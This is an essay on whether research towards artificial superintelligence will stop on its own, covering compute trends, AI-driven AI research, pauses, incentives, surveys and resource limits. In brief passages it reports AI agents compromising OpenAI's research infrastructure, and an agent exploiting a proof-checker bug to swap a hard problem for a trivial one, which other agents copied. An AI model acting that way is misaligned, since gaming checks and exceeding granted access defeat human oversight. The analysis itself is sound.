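# Will Research on Artificial Superintelligence Stop by Itself?

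## What superintelligence is, and what stopping would mean

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that would greatly exceed people at nearly every task that takes thought. Nobody has built one. Many of the largest AI companies are working towards its precursor, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across the same range of tasks. Many people in the field expect research to continue past that point because those who do it stand to gain so much. Whether they are right depends on what counts as superintelligence and as stopping, and people on every side of the debate use both terms loosely.

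### How far above people

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, places AGI at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Current models already beat people at many things, so the first AGI would be far above human level in some respects and ordinary in others. The report sets a much higher bar for ASI, which must outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. One such group would be tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably beat that group, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because with later technology they might build an ASI and hand it the problem. Systems that excel in only one domain, such as the Go program AlphaGo, do not qualify as ASI.

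Other researchers compare the machine with a single human. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Research Superalignment Should Advance Now with Alternating Competence and Conformity Optimization*, define an AGI as an AI whose solution to every task is at least as valuable as a human's, and an ASI as one whose solution to every task is much more valuable. They concede that nobody can say how much more valuable once a system works beyond what people can judge.

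An AI might outperform every living chemist, lawyer and engineer individually but be unable to match the output of the whole pharmaceutical industry. Kim and colleagues would call it an ASI but Genewein and colleagues would not, so a law against "superintelligence" would take effect at a different time under each definition.

In practice, the gap between AGI and ASI could be small, because AGI is software and anyone with enough hardware can copy it. Genewein and colleagues consider a developer that runs millions or billions of human-level systems, each working orders of magnitude faster than a person. They find it hard to deny that these systems together would amount to ASI, even though none of them is smarter than a human. If they are right, a company with AGI might reach ASI by buying more computers, and stopping research when AGI arrived would not by itself prevent ASI.

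### Scaling and effective compute

Much of the recent progress in AI has come from scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power. Performance has often roughly followed a power law, so cutting a model's error by a given percentage requires multiplying the computing power by the same factor each time. Such progress is predictable and increasingly expensive.

Better algorithms reduce the expense. If a new training method reaches the same score with half the calculations, it is worth as much to the developer as a second data centre of equal size. Effective compute is the measure that counts both, computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. Genewein and colleagues build its growth rate from three trends:

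- Hardware delivers about 1.5 times more computing per dollar each year, a rate that has held for six decades.
- Spending on hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year over the past decade.
- Algorithms have become about 3 times more efficient each year. One way to measure this is to ask how much computing a developer needs to match AlexNet, a well-known image-recognition model of 2012, on the test that made its name.

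The trends multiply together, so effective compute grows by a factor of 11.25 a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3), which they round down to 10. Ten years at that rounded rate would multiply it by ten billion. The inputs are uncertain, especially the rate of algorithmic progress, for which they cite a newer estimate of a factor of 6 a year. Using that estimate would double the overall growth factor to 22.5.

The same multiplication gives a rough idea of how much growth would survive if one source of it dried up.

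| What stops growing | What continues | Yearly growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Hardware, spending, algorithms | 11.25 times |
| Spending | Hardware, algorithms | 4.5 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Hardware, spending | 3.75 times |
| Computing power used in training | Algorithms | 3 times |

These figures treat the trends as independent, but a freeze on computing power would probably slow progress on algorithms too, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments on computers. Even so, a yearly tripling compounds to a 243-fold increase in five years. A limit on the size of training runs would leave much of the growth in place unless it also held back research on algorithms.

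Today's AI abilities would not stay scarce if spending stayed flat, either. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms alone would cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a job that now costs a billion dollars in computing would cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand dollars in ten.

Effective compute is an input, though, and nobody knows how much ability a given increase in it produces. Tenfold growth each year might bring linear gains in what the best models can do, exponential gains, or something in between.

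### AI that does AI research

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. People use the term for anything from an assistant that speeds up a programmer to a system that designs and builds its successor with no human help. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves the term for the fully autonomous case. The looser sense is more useful for judging the present, since partial automation already affects the pace of AI research.

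The idea matters because feedback can change the shape of growth. In ordinary exponential growth, a quantity x follows dx/dt = kx and doubles at regular intervals. If a larger x also raises the relative growth rate, as in dx/dt = kx², each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the solution, x(t) = x₀/(1 − kx₀t), goes to infinity at the finite time t = 1/(kx₀). This is called hyperbolic growth, and talk of a "singularity" comes from it. No physical process grows this way for long. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend the curve into an S well before that time, but they do not know where the bend would come for AI research.

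AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic, while people still choose most of the goals. Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation group METR, concludes from the eightfold figure that, if the new code is as good as the old, standard economic models imply a researcher's effective output has more than doubled. Some of his colleagues disagree.

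At OpenAI, the total running time of AI agents overtook human working time only in the summer of 2026. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The company says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system needs supervision. Over six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

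Companies have reasons to overstate or understate such figures, so an outside check is more useful. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks on the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Faster growth in training compute did not explain it. The estimate covers one company's progress on tasks with clear answers, and it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. It drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot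 check the reasoning.

None of these sources concludes that AI can already fully automate AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models rates them well below the company's own researchers and engineers. METR (2026) was uncertain about the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, but thought it unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

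The research work still left to people is mostly judging what to try next, and the evidence on how well models do this is mixed. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path, showed models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. For now, people also decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system, as OpenAI notes of its own work, and they could still choose to end the research.

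### Three ways research could end

Research could stop by itself, without anyone deciding to stop it, if money or materials ran short, interest faded, or the goal turned out to be technically impossible. Anthropic describes a mild version, in which progress flattens because returns to scale diminish or because chips and electricity run short, and considers it unlikely. Genewein and colleagues list seven possible bottlenecks on the way from AGI to ASI. Six, such as a shortage of training data, could halt progress without anyone intending it. The seventh, deliberate slowdown, is different because it depends on what people choose.

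A voluntary pause is a temporary stop that developers choose without being forced to. One company can pause on its own at any time, but if several pause together, each will want to know that the others have really stopped.

An enforced halt is required by law or treaty and backed by inspections and penalties. Unlike a voluntary pause, it is compulsory, though it too may have an end date or a condition for lifting it. In September 2026, legislators in the United States and Britain introduced bills to prohibit developing superintelligence, but no government has yet enacted such a ban.

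Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, and it is easily confused with stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says that pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress. *How to pace the US frontier*, written by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in August 2026, defines pacing more broadly as moderating when AIs above a given level of capability arrive, and its first option is a mandatory temporary pause. Amodei's narrower usage is clearer, because under the broader one a person who supports "pacing" could mean either a slowdown or a full stop. According to the newsletter Noahpinion, the biggest question in the pacing debate is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI, which concerns how research is done as much as how large the models get.

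Any of these measures must also specify what would stop. Stopping the training of larger models is much narrower than stopping AI research, because effective compute depends on algorithmic efficiency as well as hardware. Under the strictest option that the AI Futures Project describes, companies would have to spend all their computing power on serving existing models to customers. New frontier training would end, but the project expects that human researchers would keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently.

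OpenAI ran into the same problem on a small scale. In July 2026, after its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Other research went on. In August it restricted its Astra model to more secure facilities because of early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the workloads OpenAI analysed. Researchers moved other models onto the idle machines, which offset about 85% of the drop. One company in one week is weak evidence, but the incentive to reuse chips is general, because they are expensive and flexible, and restricting one use frees them for another.

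### Will it stop, could anyone stop it, and should they

People arguing about ending research on superintelligence tend to confuse three questions. The first is whether research *will* stop, which is a forecast based on costs, returns and technical limits. The second is whether anyone *could* stop it, which depends on politics and inspection. The third is whether anyone *should* stop it, which is a judgement about risks and benefits. The answers can differ. For example, a treaty might stop research that would not stop by itself, and the research might be a mistake even if no one can stop it.

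In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible. All three are reasons to think a halt undesirable, but only the first also bears on whether a halt is feasible, and it would be much weaker if those states stopped too. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, so he accepts that a single company could stop.

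In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, because they think society may need the option. Signatories can want this option to exist while hoping that nobody has to use it.

In June, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In November, its chief executive called pausing undesirable. The two statements are compatible if he meant a pause that rivals could secretly break, in which case much of his objection is about verification. If he would refuse even a pause that everyone could verify, the company has changed its mind about whether a halt would be good.

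## The case that research will not stop on its own

The argument that research towards ASI will carry on unless somebody stops it has four premises:

1. Those who could build ASI expect very large gains from it.
2. Whoever builds it keeps much of the gain and bears little of the risk.
3. Many companies and states can build it.
4. When one of them stops, another takes its place.

Together these arguments imply that no developer has much reason to stop, and that research would continue if one did. They also depend on ASI being possible and on money, chips and electricity not running out before someone builds it. Even if both assumptions hold, the arguments show only that research will not end unless people decide to end it. Some writers also claim that no decision could end it, which requires a separate argument.

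### Vinge, Joy and Bostrom

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) expected machines more intelligent than people to appear between 2005 and 2030. He used "Singularity" for the runaway progress that would follow, and wrote that if it can happen, it will. He thought progress would continue even if every government feared it, because each advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage. A law against such machines would only ensure that someone else got them first. He thought competition would also defeat safety rules, since a machine under strict rules would be less able than one without them.

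The strongest part of Vinge's case is that *every* advance brings an advantage. A company usually decides whether to build a somewhat better model than last year's, which will sell, and rarely has to decide whether to build a superintelligence. His point about laws is weaker, because a ban lets "someone else" get there first only if it binds some developers and leaves others free. Apart from the size of the temptation, he offers little reason to think that a ban on everyone is impossible. He also thought people had some influence over how the change begins, writing that "we are the initiators" and that small things set off avalanches.

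Seven years later Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had similar fears but drew the opposite practical conclusion. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay for Wired (2000), he called for "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He had genetics, nanotechnology and robotics in mind. Governments had developed nuclear, chemical and biological weapons largely in their own laboratories, but corporations were developing the new technologies for profit, and nobody could cleanly separate the commercial uses from the dangerous ones.

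Joy also thought that research projects gain momentum. Fear of a German atomic bomb drove the American project, yet the work went on after Germany surrendered. Robert Oppenheimer, who led it, argued for continuing because the new United Nations ought to know about atomic weapons. Joy thought it more likely that the project continued because the first test was so close. He still believed that people could stop, and pointed to the American decision to give up biological weapons.

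In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) shared many of Joy's fears but rejected his remedy. He argued that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". Nanotechnology, for example, was the result of a long trend towards smaller devices, advanced by many projects with different aims, so no one could stop it by closing down a single project. He expected a broad ban to drive the work underground, to people with fewer scruples. He accepted narrow bans, though, such as one on machines able to copy themselves in the natural environment.

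His distinction matters for ASI because it is unclear which kind of ban would be needed. If ASI requires enormous training runs in a few known data centres, a ban could be narrow. If it emerges from general improvements in software and chips, a ban would have to be about as broad as the ones Kurzweil thought hopeless.

Other replies to Joy concerned whether people can choose which technologies to give up. The Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* quotes the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos, who doubted that anyone could identify those technologies in advance, since people still cannot agree whether cars have been a good thing. This is a reason to expect societies to choose badly, but it does not show that they are unable to choose.

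Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, thought societies made such choices all the time. In the 1950s, forecasters promised a nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties then greatly slowed the industry. They also argued that warnings can prevent what they predict, because people act on them. Their reassurance that robots could not learn in any significant way has aged badly. But their history does not depend on it, and it fits the modest form of the argument well, because nuclear power slowed through people's actions rather than by itself.

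The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), is the most careful statement of the idea of inevitability. It holds that *if* "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. On this view, the order of research affects only the timing. A capability that researchers neglect will still arrive, either by a roundabout route or because general progress has made the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

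Bostrom named two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too hard to develop, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though science in general continued. Someone could also accept the conjecture but reject its condition, expecting research to stop before it is finished.

Because of that condition, the conjecture assumes that research will continue, so nobody can use it to prove that it will. The condition concerns science and technology as a whole. If the conjecture is true, a ban on AI research alone, which left neuroscience, mathematics and chip-making free, would therefore delay the capability but not prevent it. Bostrom gave no dates, however, and the delay could be long. He added that obtaining a capability does not mean using it.

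### What the developer gains and what everyone risks

The premise about gains and risks is easier to judge in symbols. Let p be the chance that building ASI ends in disaster, B the developer's own gain if it goes well, and L the developer's own share of the loss if it does not. A developer that cares only about itself goes on if

(1 − p)B > pL,

or equivalently if p is less than B/(B + L). The loss to everyone else does not appear in the formula.

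Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of disaster is 10%. A company would gain $100 billion from success and lose $50 billion, everything it owns, in a disaster. The world as a whole, including the company, would gain $1,000 billion from success and lose $20,000 billion in a disaster.

| | The company | The whole world |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain | 0.9 × 100 = $90 billion | 0.9 × 1,000 = $900 billion |
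| Expected loss | 0.1 × 50 = $5 billion | 0.1 × 20,000 = $2,000 billion |
| Balance | +$85 billion | −$1,100 billion |
| Highest chance of disaster worth accepting | 67% | 4.8% |

If the risk is between 4.8% and 67%, continuing is in the company's interest, but the world would be better off if it stopped. This can be true even if nobody in the company is wicked or mistaken about the odds.

The gap is so wide because a company cannot lose more than it has. One of Joy's notes in Wired cites David Forrest's argument about nanotechnology. Under strict liability, a developer pays for any harm it causes, even if it was careful. No developer could cover the cost of destroying the biosphere, so in theory nobody should begin. In practice, a bankrupt company leaves the rest of the bill unpaid. Lawmakers could narrow the gap by requiring insurance before the work starts, but insurers might not sell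 it.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that someone who expects a machine to kill them has no reason to build it, whatever others do. She compares this to eating sand, which nearly everybody avoids without a treaty because they know it is a bad idea. Her comparison works only if the builders think the danger is high. People who think it is low are the most likely to take the job, and they will keep building.

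### Whether somebody else would do it

The formula so far treats stopping as safe. If another developer would carry on regardless, the one that stops gives up its gain and still faces much of the danger. Let r be the chance that someone else builds ASI after the developer stops, with the same chance of disaster. A selfish developer now goes on if

(1 − p)B > (1 − r)pL.

If r is 80%, the company in the example would accept up to a 91% risk of disaster. As r approaches 100%, it would accept almost any risk.

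People at AI companies more often present the replacement argument as a moral one, which changes the calculation. For a developer that weighs the whole world's gains and losses, continuing has an expected value of −$1,100 billion. Stopping has an expected value of 80% of that, −$880 billion, because there is a one-in-five chance that nobody builds superintelligence. Such a developer should therefore stop. The argument that someone else would build it anyway justifies continuing only if the other developer would do it worse.

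If the replacement would run a 15% risk of disaster instead of 10%, the expected result of the replacement's work is −$2,150 billion. The careful developer should then continue if it thinks the chance of being replaced is above about 51%. Amodei reasons similarly. He writes that declining to build AI may leave it to authoritarian powers, and that Anthropic's middle way was to make safety something companies compete on. He also concedes that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom.

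The weak point in this argument is each developer's claim that it is safer than its rivals. Every developer can believe this, but not all of them can be right. A company that enters the field to be the careful one also adds another developer, which gives its rivals a better reason to say that stopping is useless.

### Why one optimistic lab is enough

Research could continue even if every developer were selfless and most thought it should end. Suppose five labs can build ASI, and each independently has a 20% chance of judging that it should continue. The chance that all five decide to stop is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one continues is about 67%. With ten labs, it would be about 89%.

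What philosophers call the unilateralist's curse arises when any member of a group can act alone and the act affects everyone. If continuing the research is a mistake, and each lab estimates the value of continuing honestly but with some error, the lab that continues will be the one that most overestimates that value.

The result depends heavily on the decision rule. If the same five labs had to decide by majority vote, the chance of going ahead would fall from 67% to about 6%, without any change in anyone's opinion.

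The calculation also assumes that the labs judge independently, but AI labs read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so their judgements are probably correlated. If they agreed perfectly, the chance would be 20% however many labs there were. The true figure is somewhere between that and the figure for independent labs. Shared opinions are also dangerous because all five labs could make the same mistake at once. The calculation counts only labs that can do the work alone, so a lab without enough computing power doesn't affect the result, however optimistic it is.

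### The people who do the work

Companies need researchers, who can leave, but many of the companies' incentives to continue also apply to researchers on a smaller scale. An employee with shares in an AI company grows richer if its next model succeeds, while in a disaster that killed everyone, the employee's life would be one of eight billion lost. Researchers who leave give up a salary, and often access to the largest computers and the most interesting problems. Their experience of training very large models is also worth most to the few companies that do it.

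Researchers also have motives other than money. The physicist Freeman Dyson, whom Joy quotes in Wired, spoke of the "glitter" of nuclear weapons and called it "irresistible if you come to them as a scientist". He blamed much of the nuclear danger on the "technical arrogance" of people who see what they can do with their minds. Grace describes a gentler attraction in AI, where working out how to make a mind from mathematics is so deep a project that it feels right to take part. She also mentions that people who expect AI to lengthen lives enormously may have a more personal motive, the fear that if AI is delayed, their descendants will benefit but they will die first. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it.

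A researcher can also make the replacement argument, on somewhat better grounds than a company, because a large employer can usually fill a vacancy. But the replacement is the employer's next choice, so the work would slow down if the person who left was unusually good or if many left together. Resigning individually is therefore a weak way to stop research, which may be why the employees' letter of 2026 asked for government help with pacing.

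In September 2026, Jacob Coxon left the AI industry after three years of training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026), he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He cannot speak for thousands of colleagues, some of whom disagree. But if he is even partly right, fear alone does not make most people quit.

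### How much danger AI researchers see

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. Random subsets of respondents received different versions of some questions, because wording can change the answers. Depending on the version, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

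Even so, 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, although 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad one. Respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better, but broadly agreed that research on reducing the risks should have higher priority.

One question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026), which later reused the question. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

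There are reasons to be cautious about such figures. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part in the survey because he thought many of the questions assumed the outlook of people who already fear extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his criticism and notes that about 20,000 researchers were invited, so only about one in seven answered. Their answers also depended on how the question was worded. Their combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could outperform people at every *task* by 2047, but an even chance for every *occupation* only by 2116. Grace and colleagues could not fully explain the gap of almost seventy years between two such similar events.

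In a later British survey, RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, existential risk was not among the ten most common concerns, and only 3% of researchers named it as their greatest worry. This can be consistent with the earlier survey because the two measured different things. A researcher can see a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe in some later decade and worry more about misinformation this year. The British result suggests that the danger is rarely researchers' main concern, which would make it easier for them to continue their work.

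AI Impacts repeated its 2023 survey in 2024. Its methodological *FAQ*, from October 2025, still listed the results as "coming soon".

Most people who publish on AI are not trying to build ASI, so the views of company heads are more relevant. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects several. Amodei had put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at 10% to 25%. Sam Altman of OpenAI had called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Both kept building. This fits the developer's calculation, since 25% is far below the 67% at which the hypothetical company would stop. It fits equally well with a sincere belief that their replacements would be worse, and outsiders cannot tell which explanation is correct.

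### Why alignment researchers say they cannot wait

"Superalignment" is the work of making ASI act as people intend. If ASI research will not stop by itself, the time for this work is limited. Kim and colleagues argue that it must begin before ASI exists, though they do not say when that will be. A system trained only for competence might start to pursue its own goals once it was strong enough. People might then be unable to respond, because they could not foresee the dangerous situations and the machine might already control the systems they would use to intervene.

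Their argument is precautionary and does not depend on ASI being inevitable. Someone who thought there was a one-in-five chance of ASI could accept it, provided that alignment takes years of preparation and that failure would be terrible. The case is more urgent if research seems sure to continue and a little weaker if that is in doubt, since the work might turn out to be unnecessary.

Kim and colleagues' plan would also help to keep the research going. They propose to train a series of increasingly capable models, ending in an ASI. At each stage, they would look for harmful behaviour under controlled conditions, correct it, and use the result to train the next model. They regard alignment as a necessary step towards building an ASI responsibly, so it would be hard to say whether a law that stopped capabilities research but exempted safety research would stop their programme.

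### What "inevitable" leaves out

Grace argues that technology is not a path the world must follow, and writes that the world "barely pursues any technologies". Many possible machines are never built because they have no value, and she counts an AI that would probably destroy its owner among them. People have also held back valuable technologies over safety or ethical concerns. She concludes that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces on them are weaker than most accounts assume.

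Penicillin is one of her examples of how weak those forces can be. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. So a large benefit does not guarantee that people will rush to obtain it. The example is weaker evidence about AI, because incentives depend on what people expect. Few people in 1928 knew what penicillin was worth, whereas investors in AI already expect enormous returns.

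Grace's more damaging criticism is her suspicion that people who argue about AI tend to treat any force above zero as unlimited, and so count a delay that cannot last forever as no delay at all. The replacement argument often depends on this habit. In her notes she quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, who thought that if the most cautious companies withdrew, another would build the fatal AI perhaps a year later, so withdrawal solves nothing. Grace replies that even a year or two could be worth a great deal, because safety research would continue, political relations might improve, and the public might change its mind and grant more time.

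The modest form of the argument survives Grace's objection. Most of her examples of restraint involve a deliberate decision, such as a regulator refusing permission or scientists agreeing on a moratorium. They are evidence against Vinge's claim that fear and law would make no difference, but they give little reason to expect that AI companies will lose interest if left alone.

All four premises are empirical, and each could change. The number of developers who can build ASI depends on what it costs and who can buy the chips. If only one could build it, the unilateralist's curse would disappear. Whether builders escape most of the risk depends partly on liability law, which legislators can rewrite. The effect of one developer stopping depends on how soon another replaces it and how careful the replacement is. A leader several years ahead could stop for that long without being overtaken. The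 expected gains are the easiest to observe, because companies reveal them in what they spend. If investors stopped expecting those gains, they would move their money elsewhere, even if nobody decided to halt research.

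## Why research might run out of inputs or money

The best argument that research could stall by itself is that it could run out of inputs or money. If each gain in ability takes several times as much computing power as the last, developers can keep up the pace only while supplies of chips, electricity and data all grow exponentially and somebody pays for them. No physical supply grows exponentially forever. Investors also want their money back within years, so they could stop funding the research long before anyone built ASI.

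How soon this might happen depends on which input runs short first and whether developers can replace it.

### Chips and electricity

Forecasters have mostly expected electricity to run short first. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, published the forecast *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* in August 2024. It estimated that the largest training run likely to be possible by 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ calculations, roughly 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit and chip manufacturing capacity the second.

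A training run at a single site could probably use 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, according to the news site The Decoder's summary of the forecast. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. In later work with the electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. Most of that range is more than one site could supply, but developers can spread a run over several sites, which together might supply 2 to 45 gigawatts. Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses, according to Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*. Electricity therefore looks like a growing expense until about 2030 and a possible barrier afterwards, when further growth would require many new power stations.

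The supply of chips is growing fast, but more slowly than it would need to for the long-run trend to continue. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. At the rates that Genewein and colleagues use, better hardware and higher spending should together increase computing power 3.75 times a year. If growth stayed at 2.5 times instead, effective compute would grow about 7.5 times a year rather than 11.25. The comparison is rough, because total chip sales may not grow at the same rate as the largest training runs. In 2024, the main bottlenecks in chip production were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the stage that joins a chip's parts together. New factories can relieve both, but they take years to build.

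### Data and ideas

Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality human text later this decade. Models can write more training text themselves, but a model trained naively on its own output stops improving and can get worse. A better method is for developers to have a model use extra computing power on a problem, then train the next model on the good answers. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go in a similar way, by playing against itself. Training on artificial practice tasks and carefully selected data now often uses at least as much computing power as the initial training on general text.

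Developers can therefore replace much of the missing data with computation, but they must then spend more on chips. They also need a way to tell good answers from bad ones. Software can check a proof or test a program in seconds, but there is no quick test of good judgement in business or politics. Even automatic checks can fail. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference at which one AI agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick, although some protested.

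New ideas may run short too. Economists led by Nicholas Bloom found in 2020 that sustaining Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, took about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. If AI research follows the same pattern, a constant workforce would produce ever smaller gains. AI systems could provide the extra research labor, though they would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

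### Which routes to ASI each shortage would slow

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI: scaling, new paradigms (fundamentally different kinds of algorithm), collectives of many cooperating agents, and recursive improvement. A shortage that closes one route may leave the others open. Their list of frictions includes six that would arise without anyone choosing them, and the table shows which routes each would mainly slow.

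| Friction | Routes it would mainly slow | What might overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little good data | Scaling; recursive improvement, if models learn from their own output | Simulations, self-play, methods that need less data |
| Too little money, energy or hardware | Scaling, collectives, recursive improvement | Revenue from AI, greater efficiency, more construction |
| Neural networks reach their limits | Scaling | New paradigms |
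| Research gets harder | New paradigms, recursive improvement | AI researchers that search more efficiently |
| AI cannot form new concepts (the "abstraction barrier") | Scaling, recursive improvement | Collectives; learning directly from the physical world |
| No reliable test of superhuman ability | Scaling, recursive improvement | Tests that AI writes; open-ended goals such as scientific progress |

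Collectives also need more coordination as they grow. New paradigms are hard to fund because the evidence that an idea is valuable may appear only at a large scale, and nobody will pay for work at that scale without that evidence.

The most speculative obstacle is the abstraction barrier, the possibility that AI cannot form new concepts from raw experience. Its proponents think a model trained only on what people knew before Newton would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. AI's results in 2026 are some evidence against a low limit on its abilities. They include a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can blow up in finite time. But mathematicians can work without new observations of nature, so these results do not test whether AI could form concepts that way.

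A shortage of money or hardware would slow research the most, because it would affect three of the four routes at once. Only new paradigms might escape it, by needing less of every input, but they are also the hardest route to forecast.

### Diminishing returns in a worked case

Suppose each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last. Nobody has a reliable unit of ability, so the steps are only an illustration. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, ability rises by log₁₀(g) steps a year.

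| What keeps growing | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time per step | Steps in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware, spending and algorithms | 11.25 times | 11 months | 10.5 |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4.5 times | 18 months | 6.5 |
| Algorithms alone | 3 times | 25 months | 4.8 |
| Hardware, with algorithms improving at only 1.5 times a year | 2.25 times | 34 months | 3.5 |

If spending levels off, progress continues at about 60% of its former speed. If hardware stops improving as well, a threefold yearly gain from algorithms still produces a step about every two years. If resources stay scarce for long, the bottom row may be the most realistic, since a shortage of computers would probably slow the search for better algorithms too.

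### Whether the money will last

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) finds that computing power, investment, data, hardware and energy could feasibly keep growing on trend until 2030. It lists a change in investor sentiment as one of the most credible reasons growth might fall short.

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) found that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together had more than $210 billion in capital spending in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, and Fitzgerald thinks a trillion is likely in 2027. Some of this pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Weak demand does not seem to be limiting the spending. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late.

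The leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would cost about $200 billion if trends continued, according to an Epoch AI projection in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. The four companies now spend that much in three months.

The big technology companies have less and less cash to spare. Over the past twelve months, they had $62 billion left after running costs and capital spending, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than they took in during the latest quarter. Borrowing has become important across the industry. *'Not everybody always wins'* (Dina, 2026) reports that the Bank of England counted about $450 billion of AI debt issued in 2026.

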